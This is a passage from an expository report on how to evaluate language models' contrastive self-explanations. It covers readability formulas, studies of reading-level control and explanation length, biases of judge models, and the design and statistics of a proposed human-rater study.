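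The average also hides misleading explanations. All five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. The rate was about 15% for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the leading ones. The benefit also varied by subject. Explanations removed 43% of errors on questions about diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas. Mayne and colleagues accept that such an average may not give enough assurance where a single failure could be serious.

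The objection and the reply can both be right, because they concern different measures. An explanation may contain information that a careful reader could use to predict the model's behavior, while most readers respond mainly to how convincing it sounds. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to give the same people the same self-explanations and test both their predictions and their decisions.

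A faithful explanation should help most when the answer is wrong. If a model labels the film review "negative" because of the film's title, and its explanation cites the title, the user has a good reason to reject the label. The user would not have that reason if the model gave its usual explanation, that the complaints outweigh the praise.

Naming a foil does not solve this problem by itself, because explaining why the answer is "negative" rather than "mixed" still means arguing for "negative". Arguing for both answers might work better. Buçinca and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which language models explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false, and people then relied less on the models' wrong verdicts. A user who worries about being persuaded could also ask for the best case for "mixed". The reply could help the user decide whether to agree with "negative",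 though it wouldn't show why the model chose it.

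## How is readability measured, and what does it leave out?

Researchers usually use a formula based on word and sentence length to estimate how hard a text is to read. These formulas can score thousands of explanations in seconds, but most were designed for school books and manuals, and they miss much of what makes a contrast hard to follow.

### Scoring two explanations

The two best-known formulas are Flesch Reading Ease, by the plain-English campaigner Rudolf Flesch, and the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which adapts it for the US Navy:

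Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 (words / sentences) − 84.6 (syllables / words)

Grade level = 0.39 (words / sentences) + 11.8 (syllables / words) − 15.59

A higher Reading Ease score means an easier text. A score of 60 to 70 suits American pupils aged about 13 to 15, 30 to 50 suits college students, and below 10 suits professionals. The grade level is roughly the number of years of American schooling a reader needs.

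Consider two explanations with the same structure:

- Film review: "The label is negative rather than positive because the story drags and the ending makes no sense."
- Diagnosis: "The diagnosis is appendicitis rather than gastroenteritis because the pain migrated and the patient has no diarrhoea."

| | Film review | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 17 | 17 |
| Syllables | 26 | 37 |
| Reading Ease | 60.2 | 5.5 |
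| Grade level | 9.1 | 16.7 |

For the film review, Reading Ease is 206.835 − 1.015 × 17 − 84.6 × 26/17 = 60.2. The diagnosis scores 55 points lower, although its logic is just as simple, with one fact, one foil and two reasons. The whole difference comes from its 11 extra syllables, because each added syllable in a 17-word sentence lowers the score by 84.6/17, or about 5 points.

"Appendicitis" and "gastroenteritis" have 11 syllables between them, and the score would rise to about 50 if both diseases had one-syllable names. A contrastive explanation has to name both, because they are the fact and the foil, while an ordinary explanation needs to name only the fact. Medical contrasts are therefore bound to score badly, which is consistent with CoSEM's result that film-review explanations were easier to read than medical ones.

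The Dale-Chall formula uses a word list instead of syllables. It counts a word as difficult if it isn't among 3,000 words that American fourth-graders (aged nine or ten) reliably understand:

score = 0.1579 × (percentage of difficult words) + 0.0496 × (words / sentences)

The standard version adds 3.6365 if more than 5% of the words are difficult. Here, a higher score means a harder text. A word list works better for "grandmother", which is long but familiar, and for "sepsis", which is short but unfamiliar to many people. But it still treats each word as equally hard for everyone, even though a nurse reads "gastroenteritis" easily.

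### What the formulas miss in a contrast

An explanation can score better when its contrast is removed. Cutting "rather than gastroenteritis" raises the diagnosis's score from 5.5 to 23.4, and cutting "rather than positive" raises the film explanation's score from 60.2 to 71.8. But the reader no longer learns which alternative the reasons are meant to rule out.

Splitting the sentence also improves the score, lowering the grade level from 9.1 to 4.5: "The label is negative rather than positive. The story drags. The ending makes no sense." But without "because", the reader has to infer that the last two sentences are the reasons for the first.

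The formulas also ignore word order. Swapping "negative" and "positive" in the film explanation makes it absurd but doesn't change its score.

Readability formulas also miss the difficulty that negation adds, because words like "not" are short. "The film is not good, since it is not true that the plot does not drag" has 16 words of one syllable each. Its Reading Ease is 106 and its grade level is 2.5, yet most adults would have to read it twice. Contrastive explanations are prone to this problem because they have to say why something is not the case. They can also be ambiguous. "The label is not positive because the cast is superb" could mean that the superb cast prevented a positive label, or that the label is positive for some other reason.

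Finally, a familiar word can have an unfamiliar meaning. A "negative" scan is usually good news, but a worried patient may not take it that way. Researchers have to ask readers to state a contrast to find out whether they have followed it.

### Explanations written for different readers

A chatbot could adapt its explanation to the reader if it could write at a requested level. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested this with 13,392 "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall. They prompted four models to answer each question once each for a reader with an elementary school education, one with a high school education and one with a PhD in the subject. The answers explain facts about the world rather than the models' own behaviour, and they are not contrastive, but writing for a given reader takes much the same skill.

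The average Reading Ease scores were as follows.

| Model | Elementary | High school | Graduate | No level requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.9 | 46.4 | 34.6 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 57.6 | 42.4 | 30.7 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 34.4 | 34.6 | 31.0 | 30.9 |

Three of the models put the levels in the right order, but even their simplest explanations were too hard. GPT-4's elementary explanations scored at the level of the last three years of high school on one formula, but at college level on the Dale-Chall formula, with an average of 9.3. Scores varied so much between explanations that the three levels overlapped heavily.

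Joshi and colleagues then asked people to take the role of an educator and judge which of the three levels each of GPT-4's explanations suited, without knowing the intended level. The study covered 400 questions, and three people judged each explanation. The majority's choice matched the intended level only about half the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. Most explanations seemed to be at high school level.

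For comparison, the researchers picked texts from the web for 40 of the questions, and these matched 79% of the time. This comparison slightly favours the web texts, because the researchers looked for each level in a suitable place, such as research papers for the graduate level and a forum of simple explanations for the elementary level. But it shows that people can recognise a text's level when the differences are large enough.

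Syllable counts can miss the difficulty of specialised terms. In an explanation for high school readers, GPT-4 wrote that the brain is folded into wrinkles, "also known as sulci and gyri", to make room for more neurons. But most participants judged the explanation to be at graduate level, and one cited its specialised terminology. The Flesch formulas score "sulci", "gyri" and "wrinkles" alike because each has two syllables.

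Reading Ease was moderately related to the level people perceived, with a correlation ratio of 0.43 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The ratio for Dale-Chall was 0.32. Estimated reading time, which depends only on the number of characters, had the highest ratio, at 0.51. Readers may have taken longer explanations to be more advanced.

A second study tested whether explanations suited the participants themselves. For 40 questions, adults with different levels of education said whether an explanation taught them something new that connected with what they already knew. If it was too simple or too hard, they saw the version for the next level up or down. Participants found GPT-4's explanations about 20% less informative than the web texts, in relative terms. For people with graduate degrees in physics, only 19% of the questions had a GPT-4 explanation that was both informative and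 written for their level. A readability formula couldn't detect this failure, because whether a text is informative depends on what the reader already knows.

### Asking a model to explain its own answer simply

In *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control*, Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov (2024) did a similar experiment with self-explanations that were not contrastive. They gave four open models tasks that included checking medical claims and detecting hate speech, and prompted them to explain each answer in three sentences for a sixth-grade, middle school, high school or college student.

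The scores moved in the requested direction but stayed closer to the middle than they should have. Five annotators read 200 of the explanations and tried to identify the requested level. They were right 23.7% of the time, slightly less than the 25% expected from guessing. They agreed so little with one another that the result may partly reflect how hard it is to judge reading levels. Still, a user who asks for a simpler explanation may not notice much difference.

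Hsu and colleagues conclude that the requested reading level didn't affect the models' answers. That seems right for most of their results, but on one dataset of online abuse, Llama 3's accuracy fell from 60.6% when the prompt asked for a college-level explanation to 55.6% when it asked for a sixth-grade one. Accuracy fell similarly for two other models, though the researchers discarded many of those models' replies for bad formatting. Getting the answer first and asking for a simple explanation afterwards is therefore safer.

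### Short or complete?

A short explanation is usually easier to read, but it has less room for the reasons behind an answer. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) studied this trade-off in self-explanations from 75 models in 13 families. The prompts didn't name a foil, so these explanations weren't specifically contrastive.

The researchers inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question, ran the model again in a fresh context and checked whether the answer changed and whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted word. In one case, the original text described an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building. Qwen 2.5 72B had to judge whether this implied that the older man was outdoors, and it answered that the text didn't settle this. When the researchers inserted "greyish" before "building", the model answered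 that he was outdoors. Its explanation cited the sweeping but didn't mention "greyish".

An older test counts how often explanations mention the words that changed the answer. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole input in every explanation, which wouldn't show the reader which words mattered. A better test also counts how often explanations mention words that made no difference, and measures the correlation between a word's effect on the answer and whether the explanation mentions it.

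Siegel and colleagues found that this correlation favours short explanations, for a reason that has little to do with faithfulness. Random words rarely change an answer. On one dataset, only 1.4% of them changed Qwen's. Suppose, then, that 14 of 1,000 inserted words matter, and that a model can explain itself in two ways (the mention rates are invented):

- Concise explanations mention 40% of the words that matter and 5% of the others.
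- Comprehensive explanations mention 80% of the words that matter and 30% of the others.

Let *t* be the first of these rates, *u* the second, and *k* the ratio of words that matter to words that don't. The correlation is

φ = √*k* (*t* − *u*) / √[(*tk* + *u*)((1 − *t*)*k* + 1 − *u*)].

With *k* = 14/986, the concise explanations score 0.18 and the comprehensive ones 0.13. If half of the inserted words mattered, *k* would be 1, and the concise explanations would score 0.42 and the comprehensive ones 0.50. The quality of each type of explanation is the same in both cases, but the ranking reverses because it depends on which words the researchers happened to insert.

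Their alternative, F-AUROC, does not require choosing a length. They request explanations at several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot *t* against *u* for each. The score is the area under the line that joins the best points. It ranges from 0.5, for explanations that give no information about which words mattered, to 1, for perfect ones. The two invented styles together score 0.79, however rare the important words are.

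By this measure, larger models were more faithful than smaller ones in the same family. Asking for a different length mostly moved a model along its own trade-off curve, with longer explanations including more of what mattered but also more of what didn't.

The test has two weaknesses that affect readable contrasts. It looks for the inserted word or a form of it, so if an explanation replaces "exultantly" with "with great joy", the test records an omission. An explanation in simple language can therefore look less faithful than it is. The test also counts any mention of a word as a claim that the word mattered, so it gives the wrong score to a contrast that mentions the praise only to dismiss it.

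### Aiming for a score

Some texts have to reach a readability score, such as insurance policies in Florida, which must score at least 45 on Reading Ease. A similar target for self-explanations would discourage needless jargon, but it could also lead models to leave out reasons that mattered.

Suppose a high white blood cell count also contributed to the diagnosis of appendicitis. The medical term is "leukocytosis", a single word with five syllables. "A high white blood cell count" is much easier to read but takes six words. If the explanation also has a length limit, like the three sentences that Hsu and colleagues allowed, the plainer wording may leave no room to mention the migrating pain. A model could also meet both the readability and length limits by dropping the blood count and keeping whichever reasons are easiest to express, even if they mattered less.

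Judging explanations by readability especially disadvantages reasons that work only in combination, because "Neither complaint would have been enough alone" is harder to follow than "The ending makes no sense".

Leaving out vomiting would do no harm, because both diseases can cause it, but omitting the migrating pain would remove evidence that favours appendicitis. Both cuts improve a readability score in the same way.

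A user can reduce the risk by asking for the full list of reasons first and then for a short version in plain words. The user can see which reasons are missing from the short version, though the full list may itself be incomplete or unfaithful.

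## Who should judge: formulas, other models or users?

Researchers can score explanations with a formula, a judge model (a language model that rates text) or recruited people. These methods use different information and tend to produce different errors.

| Judge | Information it has | Cost | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Word counts, or the model's answers to altered inputs | Computing time, sometimes extra queries | Measuring a stand-in, such as syllables for difficulty |
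| Judge model | The input, the answer and the explanation | About one query per rating | Favouring long, fluent or familiar text |
| User | The same texts, plus what they themselves need to know | About £1 per explanation | Believing a convincing explanation that is false |

The £1 figure is based on *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026), which paid 48 people £6.50 each to rate six explanations.

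A formula gives the same text the same score every time. Some formulas, such as the flip rate, also use the model's behaviour. People and judge models usually have only the text, which can't show whether an explanation is true of the model. But an automatic score is only as reliable as its components. CELL's contradiction rates, for example, depend on a classifier that may also have guided the search.

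### Rating faithfulness from the text

*XAI-Arena*, a preprint from September 2026, used a judge model, GPT-5.4, to rate faithfulness anyway. GPT-5.4 rated explanations of ordinary prediction models, such as one that predicts which customers will leave a phone company, rather than self-explanations. It scored each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including how closely the explanation reflected the prediction model's real reasoning.

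For two of the explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, the researchers compared these faithfulness ratings with a test that removes the features an explanation ranks as most important and measures how much the model's output changes. The correlation was −0.127, so the ratings were almost unrelated to the test results, and higher ratings went with slightly worse results.

GPT-5.4's ratings may have reflected the methods' reputations. The prompt named the method behind each explanation, and the method accounted for an estimated 87% of the variance in the faithfulness ratings. SHAP, which is well known and widely used, scored highest. The ratings did correlate strongly (0.749) with how stable an explanation's feature ranking was when the input changed slightly. But Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues point out that the correlation may arise because SHAP is more stable than LIME and also rated higher.

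GPT-5.4 did better on perceived quality. Its ratings correlated at 0.693 with those of the 48 participants, although everyone rated explanations of the same customer case. Its ratings also depended heavily on the role the prompt gave it. It gave lower scores as an "end user" than as a developer, and the role explained an estimated 71% of the variance in its simplicity ratings. A judge model's readability score therefore means little unless the researcher reports the role used in the prompt.

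### How often judge models agree with people

*Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Domnich, Välja and colleagues, 2024), presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, provides the best peer-reviewed evidence. The researchers had 206 people rate 30 counterfactual explanations on eight qualities, and excluded ten participants whose answers looked careless or fraudulent. The explanations were based on the output of search algorithms, so they weren't self-explanations either. The researchers sorted the average ratings into low, medium and high, and tested whether language models could predict the class. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

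Without extra training, GPT-4 was right 63% of the time. Llama 3 70B reached 85% after training on part of the human data. This figure is slightly inflated because the training data included some of the test explanations with ratings for other qualities, and people who rated an explanation highly on one quality tended to rate it highly on the others. The model scored 81% on six explanations it had never seen.

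The trained model was right every time about understandability, the quality closest to readability. But the researchers had worded all 30 explanations as clearly as they could, and none had an average rating below 3.9 out of 6, so the model was never tested on a badly written one. For new explanations, it was right only half the time about trust, which here meant the belief that the suggested change would work.

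Andersson and Wang (2026), in *Semantic Similarity of LLM Explanations in Software Engineering Tasks*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, studied explanations that are closer to verbal contrasts. Three language models explained what short Python programs do and why a software requirement was labelled "functional" (something the system must do) or "non-functional" (a quality such as speed or security). The models received the label rather than choosing it, so the requirement explanations are not strictly self-explanations. But 56 of the 60 that the researchers coded contrasted the label with the alternative.

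Ten people compared six pairs of explanations on six criteria for the requirements task, and ten others did the same for the code task. Claude Opus 4.7 answered the same questions and matched the human majority on 28 of 36 comparisons for requirements and 19 of 36 for code. It matched the majority on none of the six comparisons of clarity for code, because it rated every pair "about the same" while the majority always preferred one explanation.

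According to the thesis's breakdown, a judge that always answered "about the same" would have matched the majority on 17 of 36 comparisons in each task. Opus did barely better than that on code, but somewhat better on requirements. It never chose either of the two "clearly better" options, although the researchers had picked pairs that differed more than most. It also gave every pair 4 out of 5 for helpfulness. Some of the mismatches may be cases where the ten people disagreed with each other.

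Some of the explanations Opus judged came from an earlier Claude model, which it might have favoured. Opus preferred Claude's explanation in seven of the eight pairs that included one, and the human majority did so in six. This difference is little sign of bias, but eight pairs are too few to rule it out.

*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) likewise concludes that judge models are useful for subjective ratings but can't yet replace people.

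### When the judge prefers the better writer

A judge model can also test simulatability by trying to predict behaviour instead of giving a score. *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation* (Urban, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, tested a version of this with Selene-1-Mini, a model with 8 billion parameters trained to evaluate text. The judge read a news article and five summaries, and had to pick the one by DistilBART, a small summarising model. The prompt included three other articles with DistilBART's summaries as examples. In a second round, it also included the sentences or phrases that had most influenced those summaries, as computed by MExGen.

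The judge picked DistilBART's summary 6.4% of the time, far below the 20% expected from guessing. It chose Llama 3's longer, more fluent summary 82.8% of the time, despite an instruction not to favour length. With the explanations added, its accuracy was still only 6.0% to 8.6%. In one case, the judge correctly described DistilBART's summaries as concise and unembellished but still chose the longest of the five.

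Selene is built on a Llama model, so Urban removed Llama 3's summary to check whether the judge was biased toward its own model family. The judge then chose the human-written summary (41.6%) more often than DistilBART's (32.2%), which suggests that it was choosing mainly on writing quality. Telling the judge in each example that Llama 3's summary was not the target raised accuracy only slightly, to 11.4%.

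These results don't show that the explanations were uninformative in general. News articles put the main facts first, and all competent summaries draw on the same opening sentences, so knowing which sentences mattered hardly helps to identify a summary's writer. The judge was also small, and a stronger one might do better. But someone who looked only at the lack of improvement could have attributed it to the explanations, when the judge was at least part of the cause.

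Urban also reviews research on other biases. In one study, GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred artificially padded answers more than 91% of the time. Swapping the order of two answers can reverse a verdict, and judge models tend to favour text that resembles their own, whoever wrote it.

A bias towards length is a particular problem for contrastive explanations, which are often shorter than a plain list of reasons because they leave out what the fact and the foil share. A judge biased towards length would score the list higher for including material that the contrast was right to omit. Researchers can check for this by adding a sentence of padding to some explanations and seeing whether the scores rise. They can also present each pair in both orders and use judges from different model families.

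### A study of all four qualities

No published study seems to have tested generality, relevance, usefulness and readability together with adequate controls. A study using film reviews could do this at modest cost.

Three language models label a large set of reviews "positive", "mixed" or "negative". The researcher keeps 60 that all three label "negative". Using the same reviews for every model matters because a model with easier reviews would otherwise seem to explain itself better. (Reviews on which the models agree are probably easier than average, so the researcher should report how many were left out.)

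Raters always see the question "Why negative rather than mixed?", followed by one of four things:

- the model's answer to that question;
- its answer to "Why negative?", which is the plain control;
- its answer to "Why negative rather than positive?", which is the control with the wrong foil;
- no explanation.

If the plain explanation scores as well as the first, naming the foil made no difference. The wrong foil tests whether raters notice what the contrast is about. An answer to the wrong question can be just as fluent and contrastive in form, so it should lose marks for relevance but not for readability. If it loses equally on both, raters are probably giving one overall mark instead of judging each quality separately. The ratings in Domnich and colleagues' study suggest that this is a real risk. This control adds ratings to the matching task in the foil-change check.

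The prompts specify about 30 words and no label names, so that neither length nor the word "positive" identifies the control. The researcher has to check the replies, because models often don't follow such instructions. One of Andersson and Wang's prompts for code specified 135 to 150 words, and only 2 of 60 explanations fell within that range.

Sixty reviews, three models and four versions make 720 combinations. With five raters for each, the study needs 3,600 judgements, or 300 people who each judge 12. Each person sees 12 different reviews, one for every pairing of model and version, because reading one explanation of a review would give the next one an advantage. At the rate in *XAI-Arena*, this would cost about £3,900.

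Raters don't know which model wrote an explanation or which version they are reading. This blinding prevents them from marking a famous model up, or a control down. They then answer separate questions, in random order where possible:

- Relevance: does this give a reason to choose "negative" over "mixed"?
- Readability: could you follow it on first reading?
- Usefulness: did it help you understand the model's choice?
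- Generality: here are four new reviews. For which of them does the explanation settle the label?

Raters also predict the model's label for each of the four new reviews, even when they think the explanation isn't enough to determine it. Their accuracy measures how useful the explanation is without relying on their opinion of it, and helps identify explanations that people like but that misdescribe the model. The cases with no explanation show how many labels people can guess anyway. Because these cases are mixed in with the others, practice can't account for the difference in accuracy between them, as it might have in Hong and Roth's study.

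Some of the new reviews should be ones that the three models label differently. A rater who relies on common sense alone can't be right about all three models on those reviews, so the rater needs information about each model to succeed.

The researcher can give two judge models the same questions and compare their answers with the human predictions. The models' answers shouldn't replace the human predictions, because explanations helped the judge models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* far more than they helped the volunteers. The researcher still needs a separate test of faithfulness, such as removing the cited evidence.

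### What an average hides

Suppose ten people rate the readability of two explanations from 1 to 5.

| | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 |
| Explanation B | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 2, 2, 1 | 4.0 |

Everyone finds A fairly easy to read. Seven people love B, but three can't follow it, perhaps because it uses a term that only film enthusiasts know. A chatbot for the general public should probably use A, even though its average rating is no better than B's. The researcher should publish the spread of ratings along with the averages, and look for what the dissatisfied readers have in common.

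A measure of agreement shows whether the raters are applying the same standard across all the explanations. Krippendorff's alpha suits this study because it allows for more than two raters and doesn't require everyone to rate everything:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement among the raters, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were shuffled at random among the explanations. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

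Chance-corrected agreement can be low even when raters mostly agree, if nearly everything gets the same rating. When Andersson and Wang independently coded 120 explanations as grounded in the input or generic, they agreed on 91.7% of them, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.54. Most explanations were clearly grounded, so they would have agreed on about 82% by chance. They also coded whether each explanation was contrastive. Those categories were more evenly balanced, and they agreed on 96.7% with a kappa of 0.93. It therefore helps to report raw agreement alongside the corrected figure. Low agreement also isn't always a fault in the study, because people with different knowledge should disagree about whether an explanation is useful to them.

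### Allowing for strict raters and easy reviews

The 3,600 judgements come from only 300 people and 60 reviews, so they aren't 3,600 independent pieces of evidence. Some people give high marks to everything, and some reviews are easy to explain. A mixed-effects model accounts for this by estimating each part separately:

rating = overall average + version + model + rater + review + remaining error

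"Version" is the effect of giving the right foil, the wrong foil or none, and is the researcher's main interest. "Rater" is how generously a person rates, and "review" is how easy a review is to explain. Predictions are either right or wrong, so for them the same sum gives the log-odds of a right answer.

The analysis should also let the benefit of a contrast vary across reviews and raters. Suppose contrasts raise the average rating only because they help enormously on five of the 60 reviews. Treating every judgement as independent might then indicate a general benefit with high confidence, though a different set of reviews could easily have shown none. With only three language models, the study can support only limited conclusions about models in general, however many people take part.

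### Why the four scores should stay separate

Ranking explanations by their total score can mislead. Suppose two explanations of why a review is "negative" rather than "mixed" get the following marks out of 5.

| | Generality | Relevance | Usefulness | Readability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right foil | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Wrong foil | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 13 |

The totals are equal, but only the first explanation answers the question. Easy wording can't make up for that.

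Adding scores also assumes that higher is always better. Domnich and colleagues measured complexity on a scale from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), where 0 is best. Generality is similar, since wording can be too general to predict anything. Averaging complexity scores can also mislead, because one explanation at −2 and another at 2 average to the ideal score of 0.

Combining scores that overlap causes a further distortion. In *XAI-Arena*, the ratings for clarity, simplicity and overall interpretability were strongly correlated, so a total would largely count ease of understanding three times. The average of all eight ratings, 4.2 out of 7, also hides the difference between the explanations' scores of 5.70 for clarity and 2.89 for helping someone decide what to do next.

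Any total also requires weights, which depend on the reader. A patient may need readability most, while an engineer who wants to know how the model will treat the next thousand reviews may care more about generality. Anyone who has to pick a single explanation can first discard those below a minimum relevance, then choose by the quality that matters most to the reader.
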